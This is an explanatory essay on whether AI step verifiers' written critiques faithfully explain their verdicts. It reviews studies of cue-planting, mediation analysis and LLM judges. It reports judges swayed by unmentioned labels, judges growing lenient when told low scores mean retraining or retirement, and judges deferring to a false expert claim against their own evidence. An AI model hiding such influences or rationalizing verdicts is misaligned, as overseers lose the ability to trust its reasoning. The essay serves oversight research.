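# Do a step verifier's written critiques explain its verdicts or rationalize them?

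## How a step verifier works, and what it would mean for its critique to explain its verdict

A generative step verifier is a language model that checks a worked solution step by step, usually one written by another language model. For each step, it writes a critique, ranging from a sentence to several paragraphs, and then gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use the verdicts to choose among candidate solutions, steer a search toward promising partial solutions, and reward a model during training.

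Someone who reads a critique, rather than just a score, seems to learn why the verifier rejected a step and can check the reason. But a language model can write a fluent reason for a judgement it reached in some other way, and that text may look the same as an accurate account. Whether a critique explains a verdict or rationalizes it therefore depends on what happened inside the verifier, and a reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

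### From grading answers to grading steps

Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12, where the right answer is x = 6. It begins "3(x − 2) = 12, so 3x − 2 = 12", which is wrong because the 3 also multiplies the 2, so the left side should be 3x − 6. If the model makes no more mistakes, it gets x = 14/3. But if it makes a second mistake and turns 3x − 2 = 12 into 3x = 18, it gets the right answer, x = 6.

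An outcome reward model, which scores only the final answer, gives that solution full marks. Language models sometimes reach correct answers by incorrect procedures, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, gives this as the reason researchers proposed process reward models, which score every step. Training a model on step-level judgements is called process supervision.

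Step labels are expensive to collect by hand. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how human annotators checked solutions step by step for PRM800K, a dataset that many later verifiers build on. One automatic alternative, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), has a model continue the solution many times from a given step and scores the step by the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. The faulty line about 3x − 2 would score low because few continuations from it would still reach 6.

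### What the verifier receives and returns

The older design for scoring steps is a classifier. In the account of Zheng and colleagues it computes

r = σ( f(problem, steps so far) ),

where f is a neural network that outputs a single number and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training pushes r toward 1 on steps with the label "correct" and toward 0 on the others. For the faulty step a good classifier returns something like 0.04, and that is its whole output. It offers no explanation, so the question of whether its explanation is accurate never comes up.

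A generative verifier works in two stages. It first writes a critique, conditioned on the problem and the steps so far. It then produces a score

r = g(problem, steps so far, critique).

The problem and the steps appear a second time in that formula, next to the critique. When the verifier produces its verdict, it has access to the original step as well as the critique it has just written.

ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present in *Process Reward Models That Think*, is a well-documented system of this kind. To produce its training examples the researchers gave a reasoning model a problem and a proposed solution with one step on each line. The prompt asked for a critique of each step, then a sentence ending in a boxed "correct" or "incorrect", and told the model to stop at the first incorrect step. For the algebra example, output in this format would look like this:

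> Step 1: The 3 has to multiply both terms in the bracket, so the left side becomes 3x − 6, not 3x − 2. The step is incorrect.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing open reasoning models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 such verification chains. They kept only chains whose labels matched those in PRM800K, and these chains contain about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, they trained DiscPRM, a classifier built on the same base model, on all of PRM800K, which has about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM normally writes out long reasoning, including hesitations and rechecks, before it labels each step.

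A number comes out of this text because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Where the label is due, the verifier might give "incorrect" a probability of 0.97 and "correct" a probability of 0.03, and 0.03 then serves as the score of the step. To score a whole solution, Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM finish its verification chain, append the question "Is the solution correct?", and compute

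score = P("yes") / ( P("yes") + P("no") ).

With P("yes") = 0.02 and P("no") = 0.90, the score is about 0.02. Khalifa and colleagues note that such scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, because the probability of a single word like "yes" is naturally very high or very low. An extreme score after a critique is therefore weak evidence of how strong the case for the verdict was, and no evidence of which verdict the verifier favored before it wrote anything.

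Other verifiers use different formats. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, prompt general-purpose models to write one paragraph per step and then return the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if they find none. *PRISM* (2026), a method for refining many candidate solutions at once, has its verifier write a note of at most twelve words on each step, followed by +1, 0 or −1. Under PRISM's rules, a step that depends on a wrong step is also wrong, so "3x = 14" would also get −1, although it follows correctly from 3x − 2 = 12. PRISM computes its scores from the numbers alone, but the notes might still influence those numbers because the verifier writes each note first.

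The first advantage Khalifa and colleagues list for a written verification chain is that it "opens a window to the reasoning process of the verifier", which makes its decisions easier to interpret. Their experiments measure how accurate the verdicts are and how well they help other models reach right answers, but not whether the chain shows the verifier's reasoning. The claim rests on the format, in which the reasoning comes before the label and so presumably led to it.

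### Three histories of one critique

The order of the words does not justify that inference. At least three different processes could have produced the critique of 3x − 2 = 12 and its label.

If the verifier reaches its verdict by writing the critique, it starts without a verdict on the step. As it writes, it multiplies out the bracket, gets 3x − 6, and compares this with the 3x − 2 in the step. It labels the step "incorrect" because the two don't match. If the multiplication had given 3x − 2, the label would have been "correct".

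If the critique is a rationalization, the verifier has in effect rejected the step before writing the first word of the critique. Researchers call this early commitment. The line may resemble thousands of botched expansions in the verifier's training data, or something unrelated to the algebra may have caused the rejection. The verifier then writes the sort of sentence that usually comes before "incorrect", and the sentence about multiplying both terms fits well.

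A verdict can also have a mixed history, in which both an early leaning and the written critique contribute. The look of the line makes the verifier lean, say, 70 to 30 toward rejection, and writing out the multiplication moves this to near certainty. Neither alone would have produced the confident verdict.

Reading a critique closely does not help much in telling whether it explains the verdict. Khalifa and colleagues print a chain in which ThinkPRM-14B checks a claim that cutting a unit cube from the corner of a block removes three faces and exposes three new ones. The verifier's output goes back over the claim, describes the cut, tries another approach, then says "But I think the initial approach is correct" and labels the step correct. This could be a real check that found the step correct, or the verdict could have been fixed from the start. After the final label, the output raises and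 dismisses one more doubt about whether such a cut could change the area. That part, at least, did not help produce the label, because it was written afterwards.

Related systems do sometimes produce reasons fitted to a decision already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that decide whether to call an external tool. When they altered the models' internal state to reverse the decision, the written reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some step verifiers' critiques also mainly justify a verdict already in place. Khalifa and colleagues note, as a limitation of ThinkPRM, that such verifiers can commit to a judgement too early.

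### A path through the critique and a path around it

To compare the three histories, let x be the verifier's input, which includes the problem, the steps, the instructions and anything else in the prompt. (This x is not the unknown in the equation.) Let h be the verifier's internal state just before it begins the critique, c the critique, and v the verdict.

The internal state consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at every token in every layer. When the network produces a new token, it can use the activations of all earlier tokens. Zhou and colleagues use the activations at the blank line just before a step's critique as h. From the second step onward, x also contains the critiques and verdicts that the verifier has already written, so these can affect h.

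Influence can then reach the verdict in two ways:

- through the critique: x → h → c → v
- around the critique: x → h → v, or x → v if the verifier goes back to the original step when it chooses the label

In discovery, h leads to v through c. In rationalization, h leads directly to v and also to c, which is why c and v agree. The mixed history uses both the direct path and the path through c. All the arrows exist in any ordinary language model, because its architecture gives it access to the earlier text when it produces the verdict. Cases differ in how much influence each path carries.

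Agreement between the critique and the verdict is weak evidence that the critique explains the verdict. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), which studies models that write a structured intermediate result before a decision, makes the general point that a decision may match what the stated intermediate result implies even if the model reached the decision by a shortcut from the input.

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, measures the two paths separately. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied it to models that answer questions. For example, they took the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan and changed it to ask about Neptune. To measure the direct effect, they gave the model the changed question with the original reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they gave it the original question with the reasoning written for the changed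 one. A large indirect effect means that the reasoning text strongly influences the answer.

The same swap works for a verifier. Alongside the faulty step, take a sound version, "3(x − 2) = 12, so 3x − 6 = 12", with an approving critique. Write P(step, critique) for the probability of the label "incorrect" when that step and that critique stand in front of the verifier. The values here are invented:

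| | approving critique | critique with the objection |
|---|---|---|
| sound step | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| faulty step | 0.60 | 0.98 |

When the step is sound and the critique approves it, the probability of rejection is 0.05. Swapping in the faulty step while keeping the approving critique raises the probability to 0.60, a direct effect of 0.55. Swapping in the objection while keeping the sound step raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.45. Changing both raises it by 0.93. The two separate effects sum to 1.00, more than 0.93, because once one path has raised the probability, the other has less room to raise it further. A verifier with these numbers mixes discovery and rationalization, since the direct effect would be near zero under pure discovery and the indirect effect would be near zero under pure rationalization.

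The swap has a weakness because it fixes only the words of the critique. The network recomputes its activations over those words with the new step in view, and these activations can carry information that the words do not contain. Someone reading the critique cannot see this information, so for that reader it bypasses the critique. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, notes the same gap between the visible text and the network's internal states.

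### Timing, dependence and omission

Discussions of whether a critique is the verifier's actual reasoning tend to conflate three questions: whether the verdict was settled before the critique was written, whether changing the critique changes the verdict, and whether the critique omits something that influenced the verdict. The answer to one does not determine the answer to another.

A model's final answer can be predictable before it starts reasoning and still depend on that reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make this distinction in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, writing that whether an early answer "can later be overridden is a separate question". They studied five models that answered yes-or-no questions, and trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to predict the final answer from the state just before the reasoning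 began. On a task that asked whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, the probes almost always ranked the cases correctly, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half of the time.

The algebra case shows how this can happen. A verifier may recognize the bad expansion immediately and be set to reject it, yet still accept it if its own critique reads "3 times x − 2 is 3x − 2, which matches". An early verdict can be a default that the critique is able to overturn, even though it doesn't do so in an ordinary run.

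A verdict may also form late without depending on the critique's wording, if the verifier goes back to the original step when it chooses the label. So evidence that a verdict formed late does not establish that it depends on the critique. The point at which researchers measure activations matters too. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured activations at four points in the reasoning of a model that could act or abstain, and found that the decision took shape late, not gradually. It also warns that a probe placed at the end of the reasoning may only detect what the model has just written, so a match between such a probe and the stated reason does not show that the reason existed before the model wrote it.

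Dependence, in turn, has more than one meaning, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) show in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, lookup puzzles that it had to solve by writing down each intermediate result. In one test, they edited an intermediate result in the text and let the model continue. The answer switched to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the activations at that result with activations from a run with a different result. The answer switched in 76.9% of cases. On matched items, the answer switched only under the text edit in 111 cases and only under the activation change in 14.

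Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how far the original step drove the answer, since a model that rereads an altered transcript may respond to the alteration itself. Some of the gap may come from their method, however. Changing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt, which should give the highest rate the technique can reach, switched only 83% of answers. The puzzles are also artificial, and the model is a solver, not a verifier. The distinction still applies to verifiers. If a verifier rejects a step when its critique contains an objection and accepts it when someone writes in an approval, it responds to critiques, but its own critique may not have caused its original verdict.

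A critique can omit something that influenced the verdict even when the verdict formed during the writing and depends on the critique. Suppose the prompt contains a stray remark, "the teacher marked this solution wrong", which makes the verifier search harder than it otherwise would. While writing its critique, the verifier multiplies out the bracket, finds the error and rejects the step because of it. The critique describes the error in the bracket but doesn't mention the remark that prompted the harder search.

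Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found cases with this structure in models that answer multiple-choice questions. They added hints, such as the remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at answers that switched to the hinted option. In at least 80% of these, the reasoning did not mention the hint, so it would count as unfaithful under the usual test. They then gave the models the original question without the hint, together with this reasoning. It still pushed the models toward the hinted option. The hint had shaped which considerations the models wrote down, and those considerations carried part of its effect.

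Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of what counts as unfaithful is merely incomplete, since any short text must leave out most of a large computation. Their automatic check for whether the reasoning mentioned the hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall. When they repeated two of their comparison tests on reasoning that contained no hint words, the tests still rated much of it faithful. Their argument shows that a text can omit an influence and still be faithful in what it includes. This is less help to an overseer looking for the hidden influence, because an incomplete critique hides the teacher's remark just as effectively as a fabricated one would. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) supports that worry with cases where monitoring missed what mattered even though the model demonstrably needed its written reasoning to reach the answer.

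*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning in which a hint had influenced the model. The overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and the choice of classifier could reverse the ranking of the models. One classifier only searched for words that refer to the hint, which is a much looser standard than asking whether the text treats the hint as a reason.

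The table lists four verifiers that could all produce the same critique of 3x − 2 = 12 and the same label.

| What happened inside the verifier | Settled before the critique? | Changes if the critique changes? | Omits an influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It multiplied out the bracket while writing, after a stray remark had prompted a harder look | No | Yes | Yes |
| It recognized the bad expansion at once, but would yield to an approving critique | Yes | Yes | No |
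| It recognized the bad expansion at once, and would hold to its verdict whatever the critique contained | Yes | No | No |
| It wrote the objection, then reread the step at the end and rejected it afresh for the same error | No | No | No |

Whether the verifiers in the last two rows are faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness. CASE defines reasoning as faithful only if the input influences the answer solely through the written text. Both verifiers fail this test, because the faulty step influenced the verdict by another path. A looser definition requires the critique to state the considerations that in fact produced the verdict. Both verifiers pass, since each rejected the step for the error its critique names. The looser definition fits the ordinary idea of an explanation, because people also explain judgements they made at a glance. The stricter one matters to anyone who wants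 control over the verdict as well as an explanation of it. If influence can bypass the critique, checking the critique does not check everything that decided the verdict.

### A true critique may still be unfaithful

Anyone who can expand a bracket can confirm that the objection to 3x − 2 = 12 is correct, without knowing anything about the verifier. But this check doesn't show whether the error led the verifier to its verdict. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations in systems that combine images and text, states the general rule that an objectively correct explanation is not faithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning.

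ThinkPRM supplies a realistic way for this to happen. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once the verifier has judged one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label later steps incorrect too, an effect they call step label interference. If the faulty expansion came third in a solution whose second step the verifier had already rejected, that earlier rejection alone might cause it to reject the third step. If the verifier then wrote the valid objection about the bracket, its critique and verdict would both be correct, but the objection would not be what caused the verdict.

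A critique can also be faithful but false. Suppose the verifier miscalculates 3 × 2 as 5, writes that the left side should be 3x − 5, and rejects the step because 3x − 2 does not match. The verdict is right by luck, but the critique shows exactly what went wrong in the verifier's check. That makes it more useful for diagnosing the verifier than a polished objection that had no part in the verdict.

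Correcting the line to 3x − 6 = 12 helps distinguish the two cases. If the missing multiplication caused the verdict, the verifier should now judge the line "correct". If the earlier rejection caused it, the verifier may reject the corrected line too, perhaps with a new objection. The test is incomplete, because a verifier that accepts the corrected line may have detected the original error immediately, without relying on the critique. But if the verifier still rejects the line after the stated fault is fixed, that is strong evidence that the fault was not decisive.

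Most of this research now uses a distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They warn against asking people to judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need an explanation. They also warn against scoring explanations by comparison with correct answers, because a faithful account of a mistaken judgement will contain the mistake. A mathematician who reads a verifier's critiques and agrees with them has therefore measured their plausibility and correctness, but not their faithfulness.

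Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it always leaves something out, and it is always possible to find a case where it fails. They propose measuring the degree of faithfulness separately for different tasks and kinds of input. For example, a step verifier's verdicts might depend on its critiques for long calculations, which it can't judge without working through them, but not for a two-term bracket.

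## Tests that plant a misleading cue and look for it in the critique

The wording of a critique doesn't reveal what caused the verdict, but an experimenter can introduce a cause and check whether the critique mentions it. For example, the experimenter can run the verifier twice on a correct step, "3(x − 2) = 12, so 3x − 6 = 12", and add the sentence "An earlier reviewer found an error in this step" to the second prompt. If the verifier accepts the step only in the first run, the added sentence probably caused the rejection, because nothing else differed.

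A sentence giving a reviewer's opinion of a step is a biasing cue. Whether 3 times 2 is 6 doesn't depend on any reviewer, so the cue should not change the verdict. Researchers usually assign cues at random, or show each item with both versions of a cue in turn, so that the cue carries no information about the item.

The test measures the verdict shift, which is how much the verdicts change when the cue appears, and the acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the verdicts changed by the cue whose written reasons state that the cue mattered. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines the acknowledgment rate for models that answer questions and calls it hint verbalization. If the shift is large and the acknowledgment rate is low, the written reasons omit something that decided many of the verdicts.

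Some verdicts change between identical runs because language models normally pick each word partly at random. Researchers reduce this noise by making the model always choose the most probable word, or by running each item several times and taking the majority verdict.

### Origins in question answering

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who planted cues in question-answering prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers followed these cues, but their written reasoning didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

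Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models, using 498 questions. The acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in about 28.6% of their final answers.

All of these models were solving problems. Several research groups have now run the test on judges, which assess text that someone else wrote.

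### Labels on the texts that a judge compares

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations by Reddit users, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The judges had to pick the better text in each pair and give a brief reason. The researchers added a sentence about each text's date or author, for instance that one was from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the two sentences without changing the texts.

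GPT-4o chose the first explanation in 72 of the 100 ELI5 pairs when that explanation was labeled 2025, and in 42 when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. On the stories, GPT-4o's shift was 16 points and Gemini's was 4. Authorship labels also affected the choices. GPT-4o favored "a human expert" over "an unknown source" by 18 points, and on the stories Gemini favored human over machine authorship by 22. The models never mentioned a label in their reasons, and instead praised clarity, fluency or completeness.

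This result may not apply to step verifiers. The prompt listed the number of the chosen text first and the reason after it. If the judges followed that order, they gave the verdict before writing the reason, so the reason can't have produced it. A generative step verifier writes its critique first, so the critique could influence the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six judges and six kinds of label: the source of the text, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The title is a little too strong, because two of the judges often mentioned the labels. The table shows some of the results. A positive shift means the judge favored the 2025 text, the educated author, the male author or the Black author.

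| Judge | Texts | Label | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | stories | date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | stories | date | 29 | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ELI5 | date | 37 | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | stories | date | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | ethnicity | −3 | 46% |
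| GPT-4o | ELI5 | gender | 2 | 0% |

Gemma mentioned the date in almost half of its reasons on the explanations but never on the stories, although the date moved its verdicts by about the same amount on both. A judge's acknowledgment rate on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. Across all judges and labels, the stories produced larger shifts than the explanations (23 points against 18) and fewer mentions (2% against 10%). By contrast, Qwen often mentioned the ethnicity label, but the label barely moved its verdicts overall.

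The shift is a difference between two totals, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If the ethnicity label pushed 20 verdicts one way and 17 the other, the shift would be 3 points, although 37 verdicts had changed. The acknowledgment rate in both studies covers all the reasons, including those for verdicts that the label didn't change, so the 46% and 57% in the table could come partly from verdicts that would have been the same anyway. This doesn't affect the rates of zero, because zero mentions overall means zero among the changed verdicts.

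### What counts as a mention

An acknowledgment rate depends on what counts as acknowledging the cue. A reason might be "the first answer is more recent, which makes it more reliable", or it might mention the date in passing and then discuss something else. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* compared three classifiers on the same hinted reasoning and shows how much this decision matters.

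A search for telltale phrases rated 74.4% of the reasoning as faithful. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases where the search had found nothing. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% as faithful. Sonnet disagreed most with the search and panel on hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people. The search and panel rated 97.3% of the reasoning in those cases as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. They rated the reasoning faithful when Sonnet did not in 883 of these cases, and the reverse happened in two. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the models by one method and seventh by the other.

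This objection applies strongly to the middling rates in judge studies. An "expert" label resembles the kind of hint on which the classifiers disagreed most, so a rate of 46% might have been far lower under a stricter reading. The objection applies much less to rates of zero, because even a stricter classifier won't find a reference to the date in a reason that doesn't mention it.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to

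Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, planted a different sort of cue, a short passage about consequences, in prompts that asked judges to label a model's response to a request "safe" or "unsafe". One version said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently retired, and a third that models with high scores would reach millions of users. A fourth version mentioned no consequences. Three judges assessed the same 1,520 responses under all four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The responses were chosen in advance and included harmless answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and answers that were subtly harmful or flawed.

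The judges became slightly more lenient on average. The largest effect on the two safety benchmarks came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging borderline responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when a good score meant wide release. That result surprised the researchers, who had expected the prospect of release to make judges stricter. On those two benchmarks, the judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 published combinations of judge, prompt and type of response, became stricter in 16, and didn't change in ten.

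Only the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, so it is the judge most like a generative step verifier. Gupta and colleagues searched its reasoning for phrases about retraining, shutdown, deployment and consequences, and report no matches in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that the bias acts before the explicit reasoning and that reading the reasoning can't reveal it.

The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 4,560 judgments. The cue changed only a few percent of this judge's verdicts, so most of the reasoning had no influence to acknowledge. In the most affected group, the drop from 33.1% to 23.3% amounts to about 15 verdicts on 150 responses. This judge also chose its words partly at random, so some of the changes are noise. The search list included common phrases such as "production", "consequence" and "I need to be careful". One would expect at least a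 few of these to appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of exactly zero may mean the search didn't work as intended. It would help to have the same reasoning reread by people, or by a language model instructed to look for paraphrases.

Even a reliable finding that the judge never mentions the cue wouldn't show that the bias acts before the reasoning. A prompt about shutdown might lead the judge to write "this is general chemistry that anyone can look up", and that sentence might then lead it to answer "safe". The cue would have affected the verdict through the reasoning without appearing in it.

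### Can a critique be faithful without naming the cue?

Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of indirect influence in question-answering models, where reasoning that never mentioned a hint still carried part of the hint's effect on the answer. They argue that the hint test measures only whether a model reports a known influence, a narrower question than whether its reasoning reflects how it reached the answer.

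The results differ by type of hint. When a label in the question's metadata gave the answer away directly, its influence mostly bypassed the reasoning. More of the influence passed through the reasoning when the hint was subtler, a pattern of black squares next to the right answers in the prompt's examples. If the same holds for verifiers, a blunt cue such as "this step is wrong" would tend to produce rationalizations, while a vaguer one might change what the verifier looks for and so change the critique.

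Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the models omit hints only because a short text can't include everything. They generated 128 pieces of reasoning for each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance came close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. The two Llama models stayed below 0.5, and extra attempts barely raised the chance for the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as evidence that the reasoning was incomplete, since more attempts shouldn't help a model whose reasoning is truly unfaithful.

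The result is less reassuring for someone who reads only one critique. If each piece of reasoning had the same independent chance p of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it would be 1 − (1 − p)^16, which reaches 0.9 when p is about 0.13. So a model that leaves the hint out about 87% of the time would produce the same figure. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their method can't show, for a single case, whether the hint shaped all the reasoning or only the occasional piece that mentions it.

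### Making the judge commit to its evidence first

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for signs of rationalization and also tried a remedy. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was really better. Labels presented one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that picks out sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

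- Blind: the judge sees no labels.
- Truth: the judge sees the correct labels.
- Flip: the judge sees the labels the wrong way round.
- Placebo: the judge sees an impressive badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge decides under the reversed labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise its verdict.

The texts are the same in every condition, so a difference from Blind must come from the labels or from chance. Reveal-After also tests how firmly the judge holds its verdict. With a plain prompt that asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the five judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases after the reveal.

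Tapwal and colleagues' remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three stages. First, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't give a verdict at this stage, and it can't change the notes afterward. Second, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes. Third, it adds up the scores to get a verdict and must refer to the notes when justifying it. With this procedure, the judges changed their verdicts after the reveal in only 5% to 22% of cases.

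The judges also became better at recognizing that the summaries were equivalent. In the Blind condition, they declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases with the three-stage procedure, but almost never with the plain prompt. This probably explains part of the fall in revisions. A judge that has to choose between two equivalent texts chooses arbitrarily and can easily reverse its choice on a second look. It has less reason to change its mind if it has found a tie. A control condition that gives the judge a second chance without new labels would show how many revisions the labels caused.

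A simpler prompt, which told the judge to consider the four criteria before deciding but did not fix the notes in advance, did worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the explanations favored the padded version in 48% to 70% of cases under this prompt, 30% to 55% under the plain prompt, and 15% to 26% under the three-stage procedure. Asking for more analysis may have given the judge more ways to justify its preference for length. But the paper's example of this prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judge may have done little of its analysis before deciding.

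The measures of wording are harder to interpret. To test whether explanations shifted toward the labels, the researchers scored each one as 1 if it was closer in meaning to a description of the favored label, 0 if it was closer to the other label and 0.5 if it was equally close to both. The highest average they report for the reversed, true and placebo labels is about 0.43, and a value below 0.5 does not indicate a shift toward the favored label. The paper also gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries, so the fall in revisions is its most useful result.

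A step verifier could use the same procedure, copying out the exact line it doubts, writing its own calculation next to it, and then choosing a label from those notes alone. For the step "3x − 6 = 12", the notes would contain 3 × 2 = 6, which leaves nothing to object to. The cue could still influence which doubts the verifier records, because it is already in the prompt when the verifier writes its notes. Also, in the version that Tapwal and colleagues describe, the judge is told to use only the notes, but the summaries and labels stay in view and can still influence it. Giving the last stage nothing except the notes would fix this.

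### When the judge can check for itself

A step verifier can redo the calculation, whereas a judge that reads two stories has no way to establish which is better, so it may be reasonable to expect labels to sway the story judge. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could also check the work. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving data from one database to another, and could run code, query the database and inspect files. The cue was a statement that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and found that it met all the requirements, or that it failed some of them. The cue always contradicted the verdict the judge had given without it.

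The researchers ran each item three times with the cue and three times without it, took the majority verdict in each condition, and counted how often the cue turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The cue did this to all four judges on all five sets of tasks, changing up to 40% of correct verdicts. In one case the judge confirmed, with and without the cue, that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, but with the cue it still gave the agent a failing verdict.

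A second language model compared the runs with and without the cue and sorted the failures into three kinds. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in writing and then deferred to the expert. In the rest, it invented support for the cue or stopped investigating too early. The two smaller open-weight judges made all three kinds of mistake.

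In the Claude cases, the written record often contained evidence against the verdict, so a reader could notice the conflict even if the record never mentioned that the judge was deferring. In the two Marioriyad studies, by contrast, the reasons fitted the verdicts and contained nothing suspicious. This difference suggests that tests should check whether the verdict follows from the reasons, as well as search for mentions of the cue.

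Brown and colleagues also varied the cue. Stating that an error was present swayed the judge much more than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" swayed it more than "might". Naming a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as a meaningless sentence of equal length. On four of the five sets of tasks, the judge was easier to sway into condemning good work than into approving bad work, and a step verifier with that tendency would reject correct steps.

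### The same test on a step verifier

No published study appears to have run this test on a generative step verifier. Zhou and colleagues measured how often step verifiers reject correct steps, but they didn't plant cues. The evidence in this section therefore concerns judges and problem solvers, and how far it applies to step verifiers is unknown.

The test would be simple to run. Suppose that a researcher takes 200 correct steps and a verifier rejects 20 of them. The researcher then adds the sentence about the earlier reviewer, and the verifier rejects 50. (These numbers are invented.) The verdict shift is

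(50 − 20) / 200 = 15 percentage points.

If the 50 rejections include the original 20, the cue changed 30 verdicts. The researcher reads those 30 critiques and finds that 3 cite the reviewer, so the acknowledgment rate is 3/30, or 10%. In the other 27, the verifier gives some other reason for rejecting a correct step. It might write that the solution "does not justify removing the bracket". With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

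The 50 may not include all of the original 20, since a verifier that chooses its words partly at random will accept some steps in the second run that it rejected in the first. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* uses a formula from epidemiology that avoids having to match individual verdicts. Let p₁ be the rejection rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. The share of the cued rejections that the cue helped to cause is then at least

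R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.25 = 0.60.

It is a minimum because the cue may also have contributed to rejections that would have happened without it. If 3 of the 50 cued rejections mention the cue, the share is 6%, and 6% divided by 60% is again 10%. The formula doesn't identify which 30 of the 50 rejections the cue caused, so it describes the verifier's critiques as a group, not individually.

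The mention rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing the 3 mentions by all 200 critiques, as the two Marioriyad studies would, gives 1.5%. But 150 of those critiques accepted the step despite the cue, and it would be odd to count them as omissions for not mentioning it.

When the steps are correct, every rejection is a mistake, so a reader can also check whether the stated objection is false. A second set, made up of faulty steps with a cue that a reviewer had approved them, would show whether the cue makes the verifier overlook errors. Cues that favor the correct verdict are harder to study, because the critique may describe a real error accurately and leave out only the cue.

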